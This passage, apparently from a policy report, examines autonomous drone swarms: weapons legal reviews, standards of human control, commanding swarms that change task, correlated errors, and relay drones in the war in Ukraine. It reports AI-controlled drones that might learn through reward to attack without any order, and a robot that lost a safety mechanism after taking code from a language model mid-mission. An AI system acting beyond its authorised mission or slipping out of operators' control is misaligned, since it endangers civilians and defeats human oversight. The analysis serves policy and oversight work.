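| The contractor retrains the policy for new targets | A review of the new version | Someone decides that the change is too small |

The rules constrain the training of the combat policy least. In the United States, the first senior approval must come before "formal development", which for smaller programmes begins only after an early design review. Training can finish long before that. Even if combat training took ten times as long as the 33 minutes in the earlier relay example, the contractor could complete it in five and a half hours.

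A contractor that trains the policy with its own money is even further from review, because Article 36 binds states and the contractor's government may not know about the work. The army's duty to review starts when it considers buying the policy. By then the contractor has a working demonstration, and the army may have to pay for any changes an official requests to the reward or the simulator.

Arming the drones is much more visible. Somebody has to order the weapons, fit them and arrange safe storage, which usually involves people who know that weapons need legal review. This physical step is the best protection in this case. It would be less effective if the drones already had a general-purpose mount, because one unit could then supply explosives while another installed new controller weights as a routine update. The office responsible for radios might not know that its equipment had become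 a weapon.

Clearer purchasing guidance would help that office. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that as of May 2025 part of the Pentagon's guidance on adopting AI, a framework to help officials make decisions, was still in internal review. An ordinary purchasing form could provide much of that help if it included a question about whether the supplier or the army has any plan to use the software with weapons, and required a new answer with every major update.

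The contractor might also leave the relay policy as it is and add a separate program that chooses targets and directs the drones' flight. Reviewers would still have to examine the combination, not just check whether the controller had changed, because both Article 36 and the directive cover the weapon as a whole.

### Do these reviews come too late for software?

People who think the existing reviews are enough have a good case based on the wording of the rules. Article 36 applies to any technology, and the US directive lists changes to algorithms, missions and targets as possible reasons for a new review. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that advocates and experts thought the 2023 revision had turned a vague review process into a clear procedure without imposing major new limits on weapons. Just Security also argues for clearer definitions within the current framework rather than a complete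 overhaul.

The need to retrain also supports this side. Writing a new reward, running the training and fitting a weapon all involve people and leave records, so a review can begin at any of these steps.

Critics can answer that states designed their reviews around buying hardware. According to a note UNODA published for a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute briefing, legal reviews take place in the procurement phase, and states are changing procurement to adopt military AI faster. A missile stays much the same after delivery, but a swarm's control policy may change. If a contractor sends new weights every two weeks and a review takes three months, six newer versions will have arrived before the lawyers finish reviewing the first.

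An army with a backlog of legal reviews can approve a broad range of future versions in advance, or hold each update until lawyers have cleared it. Broad approval lets through changes that nobody has examined. Holding updates delays repairs, such as one that might stop the drones from mistaking an ambulance for a military truck. A reasonable compromise is to let repairs through after automated tests and require a full review whenever the reward function, targets or sensors change.

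Reviews also need staff. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reported GAO's finding that in February 2026 the Pentagon's independent test office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track purchasing route. Directive 3000.09 also applies to that route, and the armed services do their own testing, so the other programmes may still have been tested. But they lacked oversight from the independent office, which might notice that a new version behaved differently.

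Secrecy makes it hard to judge how well the system works. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the directive's process, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers, and noted that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has also used armed drones. Outsiders don't know whether, or how often, officials have demanded a new review because a contractor retrained a weapon. The claim that existing reviews are sufficient therefore rests mostly on what the rules require.

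CSIS proposes treating the software that links detection to attack as itself a weapon system. A trained combat policy might then need review before anyone installed it in a drone, which would close the largest gap in the procurement case. Such a rule should not cover a bare network layout. Research projects like DroneCombat would be the difficult cases, because they produce a trained combat policy but no real weapon to assess. Lawyers could say very little about whether using such a policy would be lawful, and reviewing every such experiment would leave them less time for the swarms that armies are about to use.

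## Can people control a decentralised swarm that changes task?

People can control a decentralised swarm by deciding before take-off what it may attack, where and for how long. They can't count on approving or stopping individual attacks afterwards, because that requires a working radio link and a person with time to use it. Governments disagree about whether control before take-off is enough, because they accept different standards. A swarm that changes task is harder to control this way, because decisions made before take-off cover only the tasks people anticipated.

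### Three standards of human control

Campaigners ask for "meaningful human control". Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without it. The ICRC used the same phrase in the title of a statement during the November conference (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

"Meaningful human control" has never had an agreed meaning. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, found that scholars used it to mean whether a person takes part in the decision to attack, the stages at which a person can intervene, a way to keep people legally responsible, or a design principle. Eklund, in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that the main participants in the debate disagree about whether operators must always be able to cancel an operation. Most definitions require at least that a commander understand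 the weapon and the situation well enough to make a real decision rather than simply approve a machine's recommendation.

The December 2025 draft uses the standard of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A commander needs to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, a human must assess the legal obligations, and a person or an automatic mechanism must be able to deactivate the weapon in time. "Context-appropriate" means that the amount of control can vary, so a weapon that attacks missiles over open sea may need less than one that attacks vehicles in a town. The standard was stricter in the November 2024 draft, which, according to Digital Watch, would have prohibited weapons that operate without such control. A year later, the draft no longer contained that prohibition. It said only that control "is needed" and listed measures that states "should" take.

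In the expert group's last week, the Chair changed the phrase again, to "control and human judgment". Israel's delegate welcomed the change, according to the United Nations transcript, because the old wording could suggest that a person must control the weapon throughout its operation. The United Kingdom's delegate argued that human control is only one of the controls a weapon may need. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty instead asked states to attach the word "human" to both judgement and control.

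The order of the words affects what counts as control of a swarm. If control need not be human, a program on each drone that keeps it inside the valley counts as control, and the human judgement is the decision about where to draw the boundary. Bangladesh's delegate worried that a reference to "indirect" control could reduce human involvement to something remote or procedural.

The US standard, set out in Directive 3000.09, is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under this standard, a commander must make a sound decision about using the weapon. The wording deliberately leaves out control. In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Many delegations considered that too weak to protect civilians.

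Russia doesn't clearly belong to either side. It wants each state to choose its own form of control, but its delegate called human control an important element in complying with the law, according to the United Nations transcript.

The ICRC's delegate said that existing law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to have direct control over the weapon itself. They must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. For a swarm, this is a more useful test than whether somebody is steering it.

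Suppose a commander sends ten armed drones to attack hostile aircraft over the flooded valley for an hour. Under the US standard, the commander must judge that this order is lawful, based on the drones' test results and the aircraft likely to be in the area. The ICRC's test also requires limits that hold in practice, such as a boundary and a timer. If a rescue helicopter arrives unannounced after 20 minutes, the commander must be able to call the drones off under the strictest version of meaningful human control. It is less clear whether the other two standards require this, although the duty to take feasible precautions still applies.

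### What the commander can't know

*Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), concluded that direct control of individual drones in a swarm is impossible and counterproductive. Human involvement therefore has to shift to the swarm as a whole, but a commander may not know enough about the whole swarm to control it.

Each drone in a decentralised swarm senses only its surroundings, so a commander's display has to combine reports from many drones, and these arrive late. If the display is five seconds behind and the drones fly at 20 metres per second, each drone may be 100 metres from where it appears. Verbruggen points out that live updates from every member of a large swarm take a lot of bandwidth, and that passing them through a leader adds delay. An enemy can also jam the link or feed it false signals.

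Even with a perfect display, the commander would have too much to track. If each drone can be searching, following, attacking or returning, five drones have 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 possible combinations of tasks, and ten have more than a million. The commander has to notice the few combinations that matter.

The swarm's behaviour also comes from many local choices. Suppose each drone is programmed to chase the nearest intruder. If one fast intruder flies along the south side of the valley, all the drones may follow it and leave the north ridge empty, even though none was programmed to abandon the ridge. Engineers call such group behaviour emergent, and Verbruggen warns that checking each drone separately doesn't verify how the swarm will behave. Some of the researchers Verbruggen cites think it may even be difficult to abort a mission once such a swarm starts to behave dangerously.

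Some of the specialists Ekelhof and Persi Paoli interviewed regard emergent behaviour as inherently unpredictable, while others think people can predict simple patterns and design for them. The second view is reasonable for a swarm of ten drones with fixed weights, because engineers can run thousands of simulated missions and count how often the drones leave the ridge. But the accuracy of that count depends on how realistic the simulated opponents are, and an enemy will look for a manoeuvre that the engineers left out.

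### How people give orders to a swarm

Verbruggen describes four ways to influence a swarm in flight. An operator can switch it to another pre-programmed behaviour, change a setting such as the distance between drones, steer one drone and let the others react, or alter the environment the drones respond to. The last method often uses virtual objects, such as a beacon placed on the map to attract some of the drones or a predator to drive them away.

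Such indirect methods are tempting with the relay controller by Fan and colleagues because its network has no input for an operator's orders. An operator could add a false phone to a drone's list of nearby entities, 30 metres east and 40 metres north, and a drone that had learned to approach unserved phones would probably fly towards it. In a combat version, a false enemy aircraft could have the same effect. But the operator would have to predict how the trained network would respond to the new entry, and an enemy who broke into the link could use the same trick.

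Citing an experiment with swarms that forage for objects, Verbruggen notes that controlling a swarm by altering its environment suits novice operators poorly because it requires a close understanding of how the swarm might respond. Operators in general struggle to form an accurate picture of a swarm. They often judge it by its visible shape, which may be a poor indicator of its performance. When a swarm decides by consensus, they also find it hard to tell how close it is to a decision.

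Operators sometimes get better results by waiting before they send another order, an effect researchers call neglect benevolence. Suppose a commander orders ten scattered drones to gather over the north ridge, which takes them 30 seconds. After ten seconds they still look scattered, so the commander sends a second order with a slightly different meeting point. The drones that receive it turn, the others carry on, and the swarm splits. Verbruggen reports that repeated orders to regroup can fragment a swarm further in this way. The commander should wait, but that is hard when the drones are armed and seem to be ignoring an order.

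Verbruggen doubts that swarms suit missions that need constant control or split-second decisions, which would rule out many military uses. The evidence is still limited. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli noted in 2020 that few studies had investigated how people can command swarms effectively, and many of the experiments took place in simulations or laboratories. These studies suggest that people find swarms hard to interpret and easy to disrupt, but they don't establish how often a trained military operator would make a serious mistake.

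The way orders spread through the swarm also affects control. A central drone can receive each order and assign the work, which makes the swarm fairly predictable. But an enemy who destroys that drone may cripple the rest unless another can take over. If the operator instead broadcasts one order to every drone and each works out its own part, the swarm can survive losses, but nobody can predict exactly what each drone will do. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compared several such arrangements for predictability, resilience, speed, technical sophistication and the operator's influence, and none was best on every measure.

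One of the better compromises is to let the operator choose from a library of programmed behaviours. This works without a central drone and makes the swarm's responses more predictable, but the swarm responds poorly to situations that nobody programmed it for. Verbruggen expects such "playbooks" to be the most common way to control swarms in battle, but objects that they reflect the designers' intentions more than the commander's.

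Two air defence systems illustrate the objection. Commanders using the US Navy's Aegis write rules for each mission, and somebody must insert a physical key before Aegis can fire a missile. Operators of the Patriot missile system choose from ready-made modes on a display. A commander who selects "defend area" from a swarm's menu is closer to the Patriot operator, and may not know what the designers thought defending an area involves.

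### Setting a mission, approving attacks and stopping them

A commander can try to control a swarm's use of force before launch, before each attack, or during an attack. These methods differ most when the radio link fails.

| Form of control | What the commander does | What happens when the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the mission | Fixes the targets, area and duration before launch | The limits still apply, but nobody can tighten them |
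| Approving each engagement | Accepts or rejects every target the drones propose | Attacks stop if silence means no, and continue if silence means yes |
| Supervising with power to stop | Watches the swarm and cancels attacks that look wrong | Attacks continue, unless the drones need a regular signal to keep fighting |

Setting a mission suits a decentralised swarm best, because each drone can carry the limits with it. The US Air Force tested Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones released from an aircraft. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli recount that planners at first requested a flight plan for every drone. The drones chose their own paths in flight, so the planners had to think instead about a "box" of airspace in which the whole swarm could move.

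This method's weakness is that the commander's information goes out of date. If the link fails after 10 minutes and the rescue helicopter arrives after 20, the drones may shoot it down even though they stay inside the valley and stop after an hour, as ordered. The time limit then matters most, because it is the only limit on how out of date the decision can become. A commander who expects jamming should therefore authorise a shorter mission, say 10 minutes instead of an hour.

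Approving each engagement gives a person the most influence over individual attacks. CODE, a DARPA project, worked roughly this way. Its uncrewed vehicles recommended actions to a human supervisor, who could approve them, reject them or ask for more information. However, CODE's project manager told Ekelhof and Persi Paoli that it wasn't a swarm but was closer to a basketball team, in which a few capable players follow a shared plan.

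An operator who supervises more drones has less time to review each target. If each drone proposes one target a minute and a careful decision takes 12 seconds, five drones take up all of an operator's time. With ten drones, the army needs a second operator, or the first has six seconds for each decision. Verbruggen warns that a person who formally makes the decision to strike may still fail to question what the machine recommends, and six seconds leaves little time to question it. Some situations may leave no time at all. Singapore's delegate objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system", giving the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds.

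If the link fails, requiring human approval protects civilians only when the drones hold fire until they receive it. An army may resist this rule, since an enemy could then stop the swarm from attacking by jamming the link. The army might be tempted to let the drones attack if no answer arrives within a few seconds, but operators would then be supervising attacks rather than approving them.

Supervision takes less effort per drone, so one person can oversee more of them, but it is also boring. Verbruggen notes that supervisors lose attention and need time to understand the situation before they can take over in an emergency. A supervisor who has watched a quiet screen for 50 minutes may have five seconds to recognise the helicopter, decide that the drones are about to attack it and press the button.

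The order to stop must then reach every drone. If each of ten drones has a 95% chance of receiving it, independently of the others, the chance that all ten do is 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one keeps fighting. Repeating the order helps with random interference, but does little if a jammer blocks every attempt or a drone has flown behind a mountain.

Designers can reverse the arrangement so that each drone may attack only while it keeps receiving a signal, and must stop if it loses the link. The December draft doesn't require either solution. It calls for weapons that people can deactivate in time "and/or" that contain a mechanism to shut themselves down. A swarm that nobody can contact could therefore satisfy that measure with a shutdown timer.

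No combination of these methods gives a commander continuous control over a swarm in a valley where communications are jammed. Mission limits hold up best under jamming, and they can meet the ICRC's test if the area is small, the time is short and the likely effects are clear. However, they don't meet a requirement that a person always be able to cancel an attack.

### Three ways a task can change

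The methods above assume that the commander knows what task the swarm is doing. That may stop being true if the task changes in flight, and it matters a great deal who or what makes the change.

An operator can order the change, for example by taking five drones off relay work and telling them to attack hostile aircraft using a combat policy already on board. This is the easiest case to control, because the operator decides at a known time and can set new limits with the order. It can still go wrong if only some of the drones receive the order. Three might start fighting while two continue to relay calls, leaving the three without the support the operator had counted on.

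The swarm can also switch tasks by itself within bounds that people set in advance. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe drones that use a library of behaviours to search an area, exchange updates and, once they find the object they are looking for, change to tracking or even targeting it. A person wrote the rule for switching, but the drones apply it without a human decision at the time. For a relay swarm with weapons, the rule might be to engage any aircraft that attacks one of the drones. The commander would then have authorised the engagement task hours before it began, without knowing whether it would begin.

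The danger depends on which tasks the swarm is allowed to switch between. Switching from relaying to fighting at the wrong time can kill people, while a mistimed switch between searching and tracking can't do so directly, although the swarm's reports may lead someone else to attack. It therefore makes sense to require a new human decision before the swarm switches to using force.

Finally, learning can alter the task. If the controller's weights keep changing during flight, the drones may gradually adopt behaviour that nobody tested. For example, an armed swarm rewarded for keeping relay links open might learn to attack suspicious vehicles near the transmitters because the links last longer when it does. The swarm would start attacking without an operator's order and without triggering any rule for switching tasks.

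In Fan and colleagues' design, training ends before the drones fly. When engineers retrain the same architecture for combat, they change the task between missions, which is a matter more for legal review than for control in flight. But a swarm can also change its own behaviour without updating any weights. In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a robot obtained new code from a language model during its mission and lost a safety mechanism in the process.

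All three changes may look the same from the ground. Verbruggen notes that an adversary probably can't tell whether a swarm is armed, gathering information or doing some other job. A relay swarm that changes formation to improve coverage could look as if it were preparing to attack, and the other side might fire first.

### The clause on mission parameters

The December draft has a clause for tasks that change without an order. Under it, states should ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", including through machine learning in real time. Mission parameters are the limits and goals that people set for an operation, such as which targets the drones may attack and where.

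The clause deals well with the swarm that teaches itself to attack vehicles, because the type of target changed and no person intervened. It is less clear whether the clause covers the rewritten code in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. The robots changed only how they carried out their mission, so a state could argue that the system modified no mission parameter. Losing a safety mechanism could matter more than a small change to the search area, but the clause refers to the mission, not to the software that performs it.

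The word "significantly" creates another gap. Moving a mission's boundary by ten metres is probably insignificant over open fields but very significant beside a hospital. Unless reviewers add the steps together, a swarm could also move its boundary a kilometre, ten metres at a time, without making a significant change. Docherty described the corresponding measure in the July draft more strictly, as an assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters.

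The clause covers changes that the system makes without human intervention. It therefore doesn't apply when a person orders the change, and it doesn't stop engineers from retraining a relay design for combat.

Switching tasks within preset bounds is the disputed case. On 4 September, Türkiye's delegate stated for the record that paragraph 36(d), which appears to be the September version of this clause, doesn't rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. The delegate gave self-protection and navigation as examples, according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye also said that references to control and human judgment shouldn't be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

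This reading makes sense for navigation. A drone that changes course to avoid a cliff hasn't modified its mission, and a rule that required a person to approve every turn would make autonomous flight impossible. Self-protection is different because it can involve force. A relay drone could protect itself by dodging a missile or by destroying the truck that launched it.

How much Türkiye's reading permits depends on how narrow the authorisation is. If the order allows the drones to relay calls and to shoot down uncrewed aircraft that come within 200 metres of them, a commander has considered that use of force and its limits. If the order allows them to "support operations in the valley", almost any task falls within the authorised parameters, so the clause restricts very little. A better version would require a human to name and authorise each task that involves force, and to set its targets,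 area and time limit. Türkiye's reading allows this but doesn't require it.

### When ten drones make the same mistake

Control before launch relies on knowing how often the drones make mistakes, and a swarm's average error rate can hide the most dangerous mistakes. Suppose ten drones each examine one object, and each has a 1% chance of mistaking a civilian object for a target. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.6%. The expected number of errors is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 per mission, or one in every ten missions on average.

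Independence is a doubtful assumption when all the drones run the same policy and recognition software. If that software mistakes irrigation pipes for a rocket launcher in low evening light, every drone with a similar view will probably make the same mistake. In the extreme case, all ten drones are right or all ten are wrong. The table compares full independence, this extreme case, and a case in between, where the drones' views are so alike on half of all missions that they succeed or fail together, and they are independent on the rest.

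| How the drones err | Expected errors per mission | Chance of at least one error | Chance that all ten err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1 | 9.6% | 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Together on half of missions | 0.1 | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Always together | 0.1 | 1% | 1% |

The expected number of errors never changes, but the worst case goes from practically impossible to one mission in 100. The spread of outcomes grows according to the formula

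variance = n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) ρ]

where n is the number of drones, p is each drone's chance of error, and ρ is the correlation between two drones' errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With ten drones and p = 0.01, the variance rises from 0.099 to 0.99, a tenfold increase.

Shared errors are also harder to find in tests. If the drones err independently, 100 test missions will almost certainly reveal several mistakes. But if they always err together, on 1% of missions, there is a 37% chance (0.99<sup>100</sup>) that all 100 missions go without a mistake, so the more dangerous swarm could pass with a better record.

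Having the drones check one another doesn't help much either. If three drones must agree on what an object is before any of them attacks, and each is wrong 1% of the time, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.01<sup>3</sup>, or one in a million, when their errors are independent, but still 1% when their errors are identical. Different sensors or separately trained recognition software would make agreement more informative, but would add weight and work. Drones also view objects from different angles, so their errors will rarely match perfectly, but an army would have to measure how closely they do.

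In relay work, mistakes of this kind usually do little harm. A drone that mistakes an abandoned radio for a phone may hover in the wrong place, and one person in ten loses service until it moves. If all the drones make that mistake, the valley loses its network for a while. This can be serious in a flood, but the drones can go back and restore the signal, whereas they can't undo an attack.

Relay work also never requires a drone to know who is holding the phone. A soldier, a nurse and a child count equally towards coverage, so confusing them does not affect the reward, and training does not correct the mistake. In an engagement task, whether an attack is lawful depends on who the target is. A swarm could do excellent relay work for years without providing any evidence that it can tell these people apart.

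Shared errors also make it harder for a supervisor to stop the swarm in time. Ten drones that misread the same scene may attack within the same second, whereas independent mistakes tend to come one at a time, so a supervisor who notices the first may prevent the next. A commander can reduce this risk by setting a rule before launch that only one drone may attack at a time, with a pause for someone to check the result. This slows the swarm and requires a working link, so a cautious design would hold the other nine drones back if no reply came.

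## How does this differ from the weapons the debate was built on?

Each of the weapons that shaped the debate attacks a particular kind of target, and the older ones have hardware that limits them to that kind. A swarm controller has no target of its own and can help relay phone calls or carry out an attack. In the war in Ukraine, drones that only relay signals already make some attacks possible.

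### Phalanx, Harpy and Kargu-2

Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has put on warships since about 1980 to shoot down missiles in the last seconds before they hit. Its radar finds fast objects heading for the ship, and a computer calculates from their speed and course whether they are a threat. In automatic mode, the gun then aims and fires by itself. The crew decides when to turn that mode on but may not have time to approve each shot at an incoming missile.

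Phalanx's radar, short-range gun and mounting on a ship restrict it to this job, but modified versions have taken on other tasks. The US Army uses one on land against rockets and mortar shells, with ammunition that self-destructs in the air so that fewer live rounds fall on the people below. A later naval version has an infrared camera for targeting small boats and helicopters. Both changes required new equipment as well as new software.

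Israel Aerospace Industries developed Harpy in the 1980s to destroy air defences. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints a 2021 Verge article by James Vincent that describes it as a cross between a missile and a fixed-wing drone. Harpy can circle for up to nine hours, searching for air-defence radar signals, and it dives on any radar it finds. The long flight time matters because crews often switch their radars off to avoid attracting such weapons.

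Nobody picks the individual radar that Harpy attacks, so it fits the definition of an autonomous weapon well, and its manufacturer calls it one. But an army can't retrain it to attack trucks, because a truck sends out no radar signal. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Vincent that a child walking down the street won't have a high-powered radar in a backpack. Harpy's narrow target signature (the pattern a weapon looks for) gives civilians some protection, but a radar on a hospital roof would match it too.

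The Kargu-2 is much less specialised. It is a quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM that dives into its target and explodes. An operator can fly it, or it can steer itself using a camera and image recognition. STM advertises it for use against "stationary or mobile targets (i.e. vehicle, person etc.)". A camera can capture almost anything, so the recognition software defines the target signature, and changing the software or a setting could alter what the drone attacks.

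### What happened in Libya

The Kargu-2 became famous because of a few sentences in a March 2021 report by the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya. The panel described a 2020 offensive by forces of the UN-backed government in Tripoli against troops loyal to Khalifa Haftar. It wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops, and that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

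The report therefore places the Kargu-2 in the conflict and describes how its users had set it up. It doesn't establish that a Kargu-2 attacked without a link, chose its own target or killed anybody. The word "or" leaves open which aircraft carried out which attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London pointed out that casualties are hard to attribute to any one weapon because the battle also involved long-range missiles and howitzers. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the report doesn't say for certain that such systems killed people.

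The panel did mention "significant casualties", but the phrase comes straight after a reference to Pantsir air-defence systems and seems to describe those. Vincent took it to mean Haftar's troops.

Experts also disagreed about whether the drones used machine learning to find targets. Kallenborn thought the report heavily implied it. McDonald thought the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously, but did not conclude that it had. More battlefield evidence might not have settled this because, as Kallenborn said, a Kargu-2 looks the same whether it flies itself or a person flies it.

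The table compares these weapons with the relay controller.

| System | Sensor | What it treats as a target | Means of attack | What a new kind of target would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Radar | A fast object heading for the ship | Gun | New software, and often a new sensor or ammunition |
| Harpy | Radar receiver | An active air-defence radar | Warhead | A different sensor |
| Kargu-2 | Camera | Whatever the operator or the recognition software picks out | Warhead | New recognition software or a different setting |
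| Relay controller | Whatever the drone carries | Nothing | None | New weights, a weapon and probably new sensors |

In 2021 the ICRC told states that armies mostly used autonomous weapons against certain types of military object, for limited periods, in restricted areas without civilians and under close supervision. It said its proposed limits were in line with that practice. Harpy's receiver already enforces most of what a limit on target types would require. A Kargu-2 or a camera-equipped armed swarm needs software or an operator to enforce the limit.

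### Is a relay controller more like a radio or a weapon?

A manufacturer of relay software could argue that its product is no more a weapon than a radio or an autopilot, since many missiles and every airliner contain both.

Removing an armed swarm's components one at a time is a reasonable way to test this argument. Without warheads or guns, the drones can attack only by crashing into something. Without recognition software or a person to supply targets, they cannot identify what to attack. Without the coordination controller, they would operate separately and might duplicate each other's work, but each could still find and attack a target if it had its own flight software.

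The weapon, then, is the part that does the damage, and it is autonomous if a rule triggers it against a recognised target without anyone choosing that target. Coordination can make a group of weapons much more effective, but it doesn't make them weapons. By this test, the manufacturer is right about a controller trained only for relay work.

The comparison with an autopilot still slightly understates the danger. An autopilot flies to coordinates entered by a person or another program. The relay policy that Fan and colleagues trained chooses its own movements in response to the phones around it, and it has learned to approach the people who carry them. Someone who fixed a bomb to a drone with an ordinary autopilot would still have to enter a destination, whereas a drone running the relay policy would carry the bomb towards people without further instructions, although a separate trigger would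 have to release it.

The argument fails for the weights trained in DroneCombat. The layout is nearly the same, but those weights hold learned behaviour for aiming at an opponent and outmanoeuvring it, which no radio has. It would be reasonable to call them a weapon component even when they are only a file on a laptop. The published layout, without trained weights, is closer to an engineering textbook.

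The two sets of weights would be hard to tell apart by looking at them. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* warns that even examining the inside of a weapon won't always show what it can do. An inspector would have to know which sensor readings each set takes as input and run it in a simulator.

### How a relay supports an attack

On 29 September 2026 Russian forces released footage of a drone striking the Inkom business centre in Kyiv. According to Serhii Beskrestnov, a defence technology adviser to Ukraine's president, a jet-powered Geran-5 attack drone hit the building while another jet-powered drone circled nearly three kilometres above it (Moroziuk, 2026, *'Very difficult to defeat'*). He said the second drone relayed signals for the first, filmed the attack and sent the video back at once.

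The details come from an official on one side, but the Russian footage fits them. In this attack the circling drone did the same job as the relay drones over the flooded valley. "Benign" therefore describes how relay drones are used, not the relay task itself.

The drones use mesh networking, in which every radio can pass on data for the others and the route is chosen automatically. According to Moroziuk, the chain starts at ground stations near the front line or along Ukraine's borders with Russia and Belarus, and continues from drone to drone. Russia turned to this method after SpaceX blocked its unauthorised Starlink satellite terminals in February. Michael Bohnert of the research organisation RAND compares a mesh to several lines of people passing buckets to a fire, where buckets can also move between lines.

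The extra lines make a signal more likely to get through. If a signal has to make three hops and each works 90% of the time, a single chain works 0.9<sup>3</sup> ≈ 73% of the time. If each hop has two independent routes, the hop fails only when both routes fail, so it works 1 − 0.1<sup>2</sup> = 99% of the time, and all three hops work about 97% of the time. In practice a jammer may block both routes at once, so the real gain is smaller.

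Militarnyi's *KI Insights* (2026), which passes on findings from a Kyiv research centre, reports Ukrainian estimates that such chains keep a stable connection up to 150–175 km from the farthest ground station. That is about twice the range of the Russian mesh systems documented in 2025. Poor or delayed video limits the range, but this matters less because Russia mainly uses the drones against fixed targets, such as railways and fuel depots.

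Both sides use relays with smaller drones too. *Свободная охота* (2026), in the Russian government newspaper Российская газета, describes a repeater called Retrik that extends the range of explosive first-person-view drones to 60 km. The newspaper visited a Russian regiment for the article, so the figure is one side's claim. In October the Ukrainian company TAF Industries released an upgraded relay drone, according to Militarnyi's *Digital Communications and Video Frequency Selection* (2026). 15min's *JAV perima Ukrainos patirtį naudojant dronus retransliatorius* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that the US military is also adopting Ukraine's practice of using relay drones to extend range.

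In the Kyiv strike, a person steered the attacking drone through a relay. The relay made the attack possible but kept a human in control, so the attack wouldn't count as autonomous. Without a relay, a drone at that distance would have to fly to a preset location or find its target by itself. A rule against carrying data for armed drones could therefore push an army towards more autonomy.

An army that uses relief drones for attacks also puts the relief work at risk. Under IHL, an object can become a military objective because of how a party to the conflict uses it. If the drones over the valley start relaying video for an attack, the enemy may be entitled to shoot them down, even though they also relay calls for ambulances. The enemy would still have to weigh the expected harm to civilians.

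### A relay swarm for combat vehicles

Some research on relay swarms is military from the start. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Collaborative UAV Relay Networks under Jamming Attacks*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) simulated five drones that relay data between five pairs of ground combat vehicles while two jammers interfere with their signals. Like Fan and colleagues, they used centralised training with decentralised execution.

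Whether data gets through depends on how strong the signal is compared with everything else the receiver picks up:

γ = P · d<sup>−2</sup> / (σ² + I<sub>co</sub> + I<sub>jam</sub>)

Here P is the transmitter's power, d is its distance from the receiver and σ² is background noise. I<sub>co</sub> is interference from friendly transmitters, and I<sub>jam</sub> is interference from the jammers. If a drone moves from 40 metres to 20 metres from a vehicle, it receives that vehicle's signal four times as strongly. But if the move also halves its distance from the only significant jammer, the jamming becomes four times as strong too. When jamming is much stronger than the other interference, the move barely improves reception.

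The drone must then send the data down to the second vehicle, and the slower of the two links sets the overall speed. If the drone can receive 6 megabits per second but deliver only 2, the vehicles get 2. Moving the drone away from the jammer helps it receive but doesn't reduce the jamming at the second vehicle. To overcome that jamming, the drone has to move closer to the vehicle or transmit with more power. At each step it chooses one of seven movements and one of three power levels, for 21 possible actions.

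The main reward combines the total data rate with a bonus for sharing the work and penalties for collision risk and energy use. Nguyen and colleagues report that the drones delivered about 50% more data than rule-based methods did, with almost no collisions. The drones also learned to position themselves against jamming, although nobody had programmed them to do so.

These results are promising but weak evidence about a real battlefield. They come from one training run, and the jammers stay still, less than nine metres apart. A real opponent could move its jammers once it saw where the drones went.

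The drones receive the positions of nearby vehicles and the quality of the radio links, but nothing that identifies the vehicles as combat vehicles. The same weights could serve ambulances that moved in a similar way. The reward counts the amount of data, not its content, so a medical message and a target's coordinates of the same length are worth the same. The controller doesn't find or attack targets, but better communications would help the combat vehicles fight.

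### Have armies used swarms in battle?

The evidence on swarms is less clear than the evidence on relays, partly because people use the word "swarm" loosely. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls it one of the most overused words in the war and notes that people routinely apply it to large attacks by Russian Shahed drones. Here, drones count as a swarm only if they coordinate in flight, so a hundred drones flying separate preset routes without coordinating are not a swarm. The mesh drones over Kyiv share data automatically, but Moroziuk describes pilots steering them remotely, so sharing a network doesn't make them a decentralised swarm.

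Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, state that Ukraine already uses swarm systems and argue that NATO should quickly follow. Their opinion is informed and quite plausible, but readers can't tell from the word "swarm" alone how much the drones decide for themselves. A swarm that divides up targets chosen by a person is very different from one that looks for its own.

Commercial announcements are weaker evidence. In July 2026 the software company Swarmer agreed to integrate its swarm-control technology with an American platform, according to РБК-Україна's *Досвід українських дронів піде на навчання ШІ для США* (2026). The agreement is evidence of demand for the software but not of its performance in battle. Militarnyi's *In the U.S., a Black Hawk Helicopter Deployed a Swarm* (2026) describes Anduril's Altius-700 drones autonomously detecting targets and exchanging data after a helicopter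 launched them. The demonstration took place in the United States, where no enemy was trying to jam or deceive the drones.

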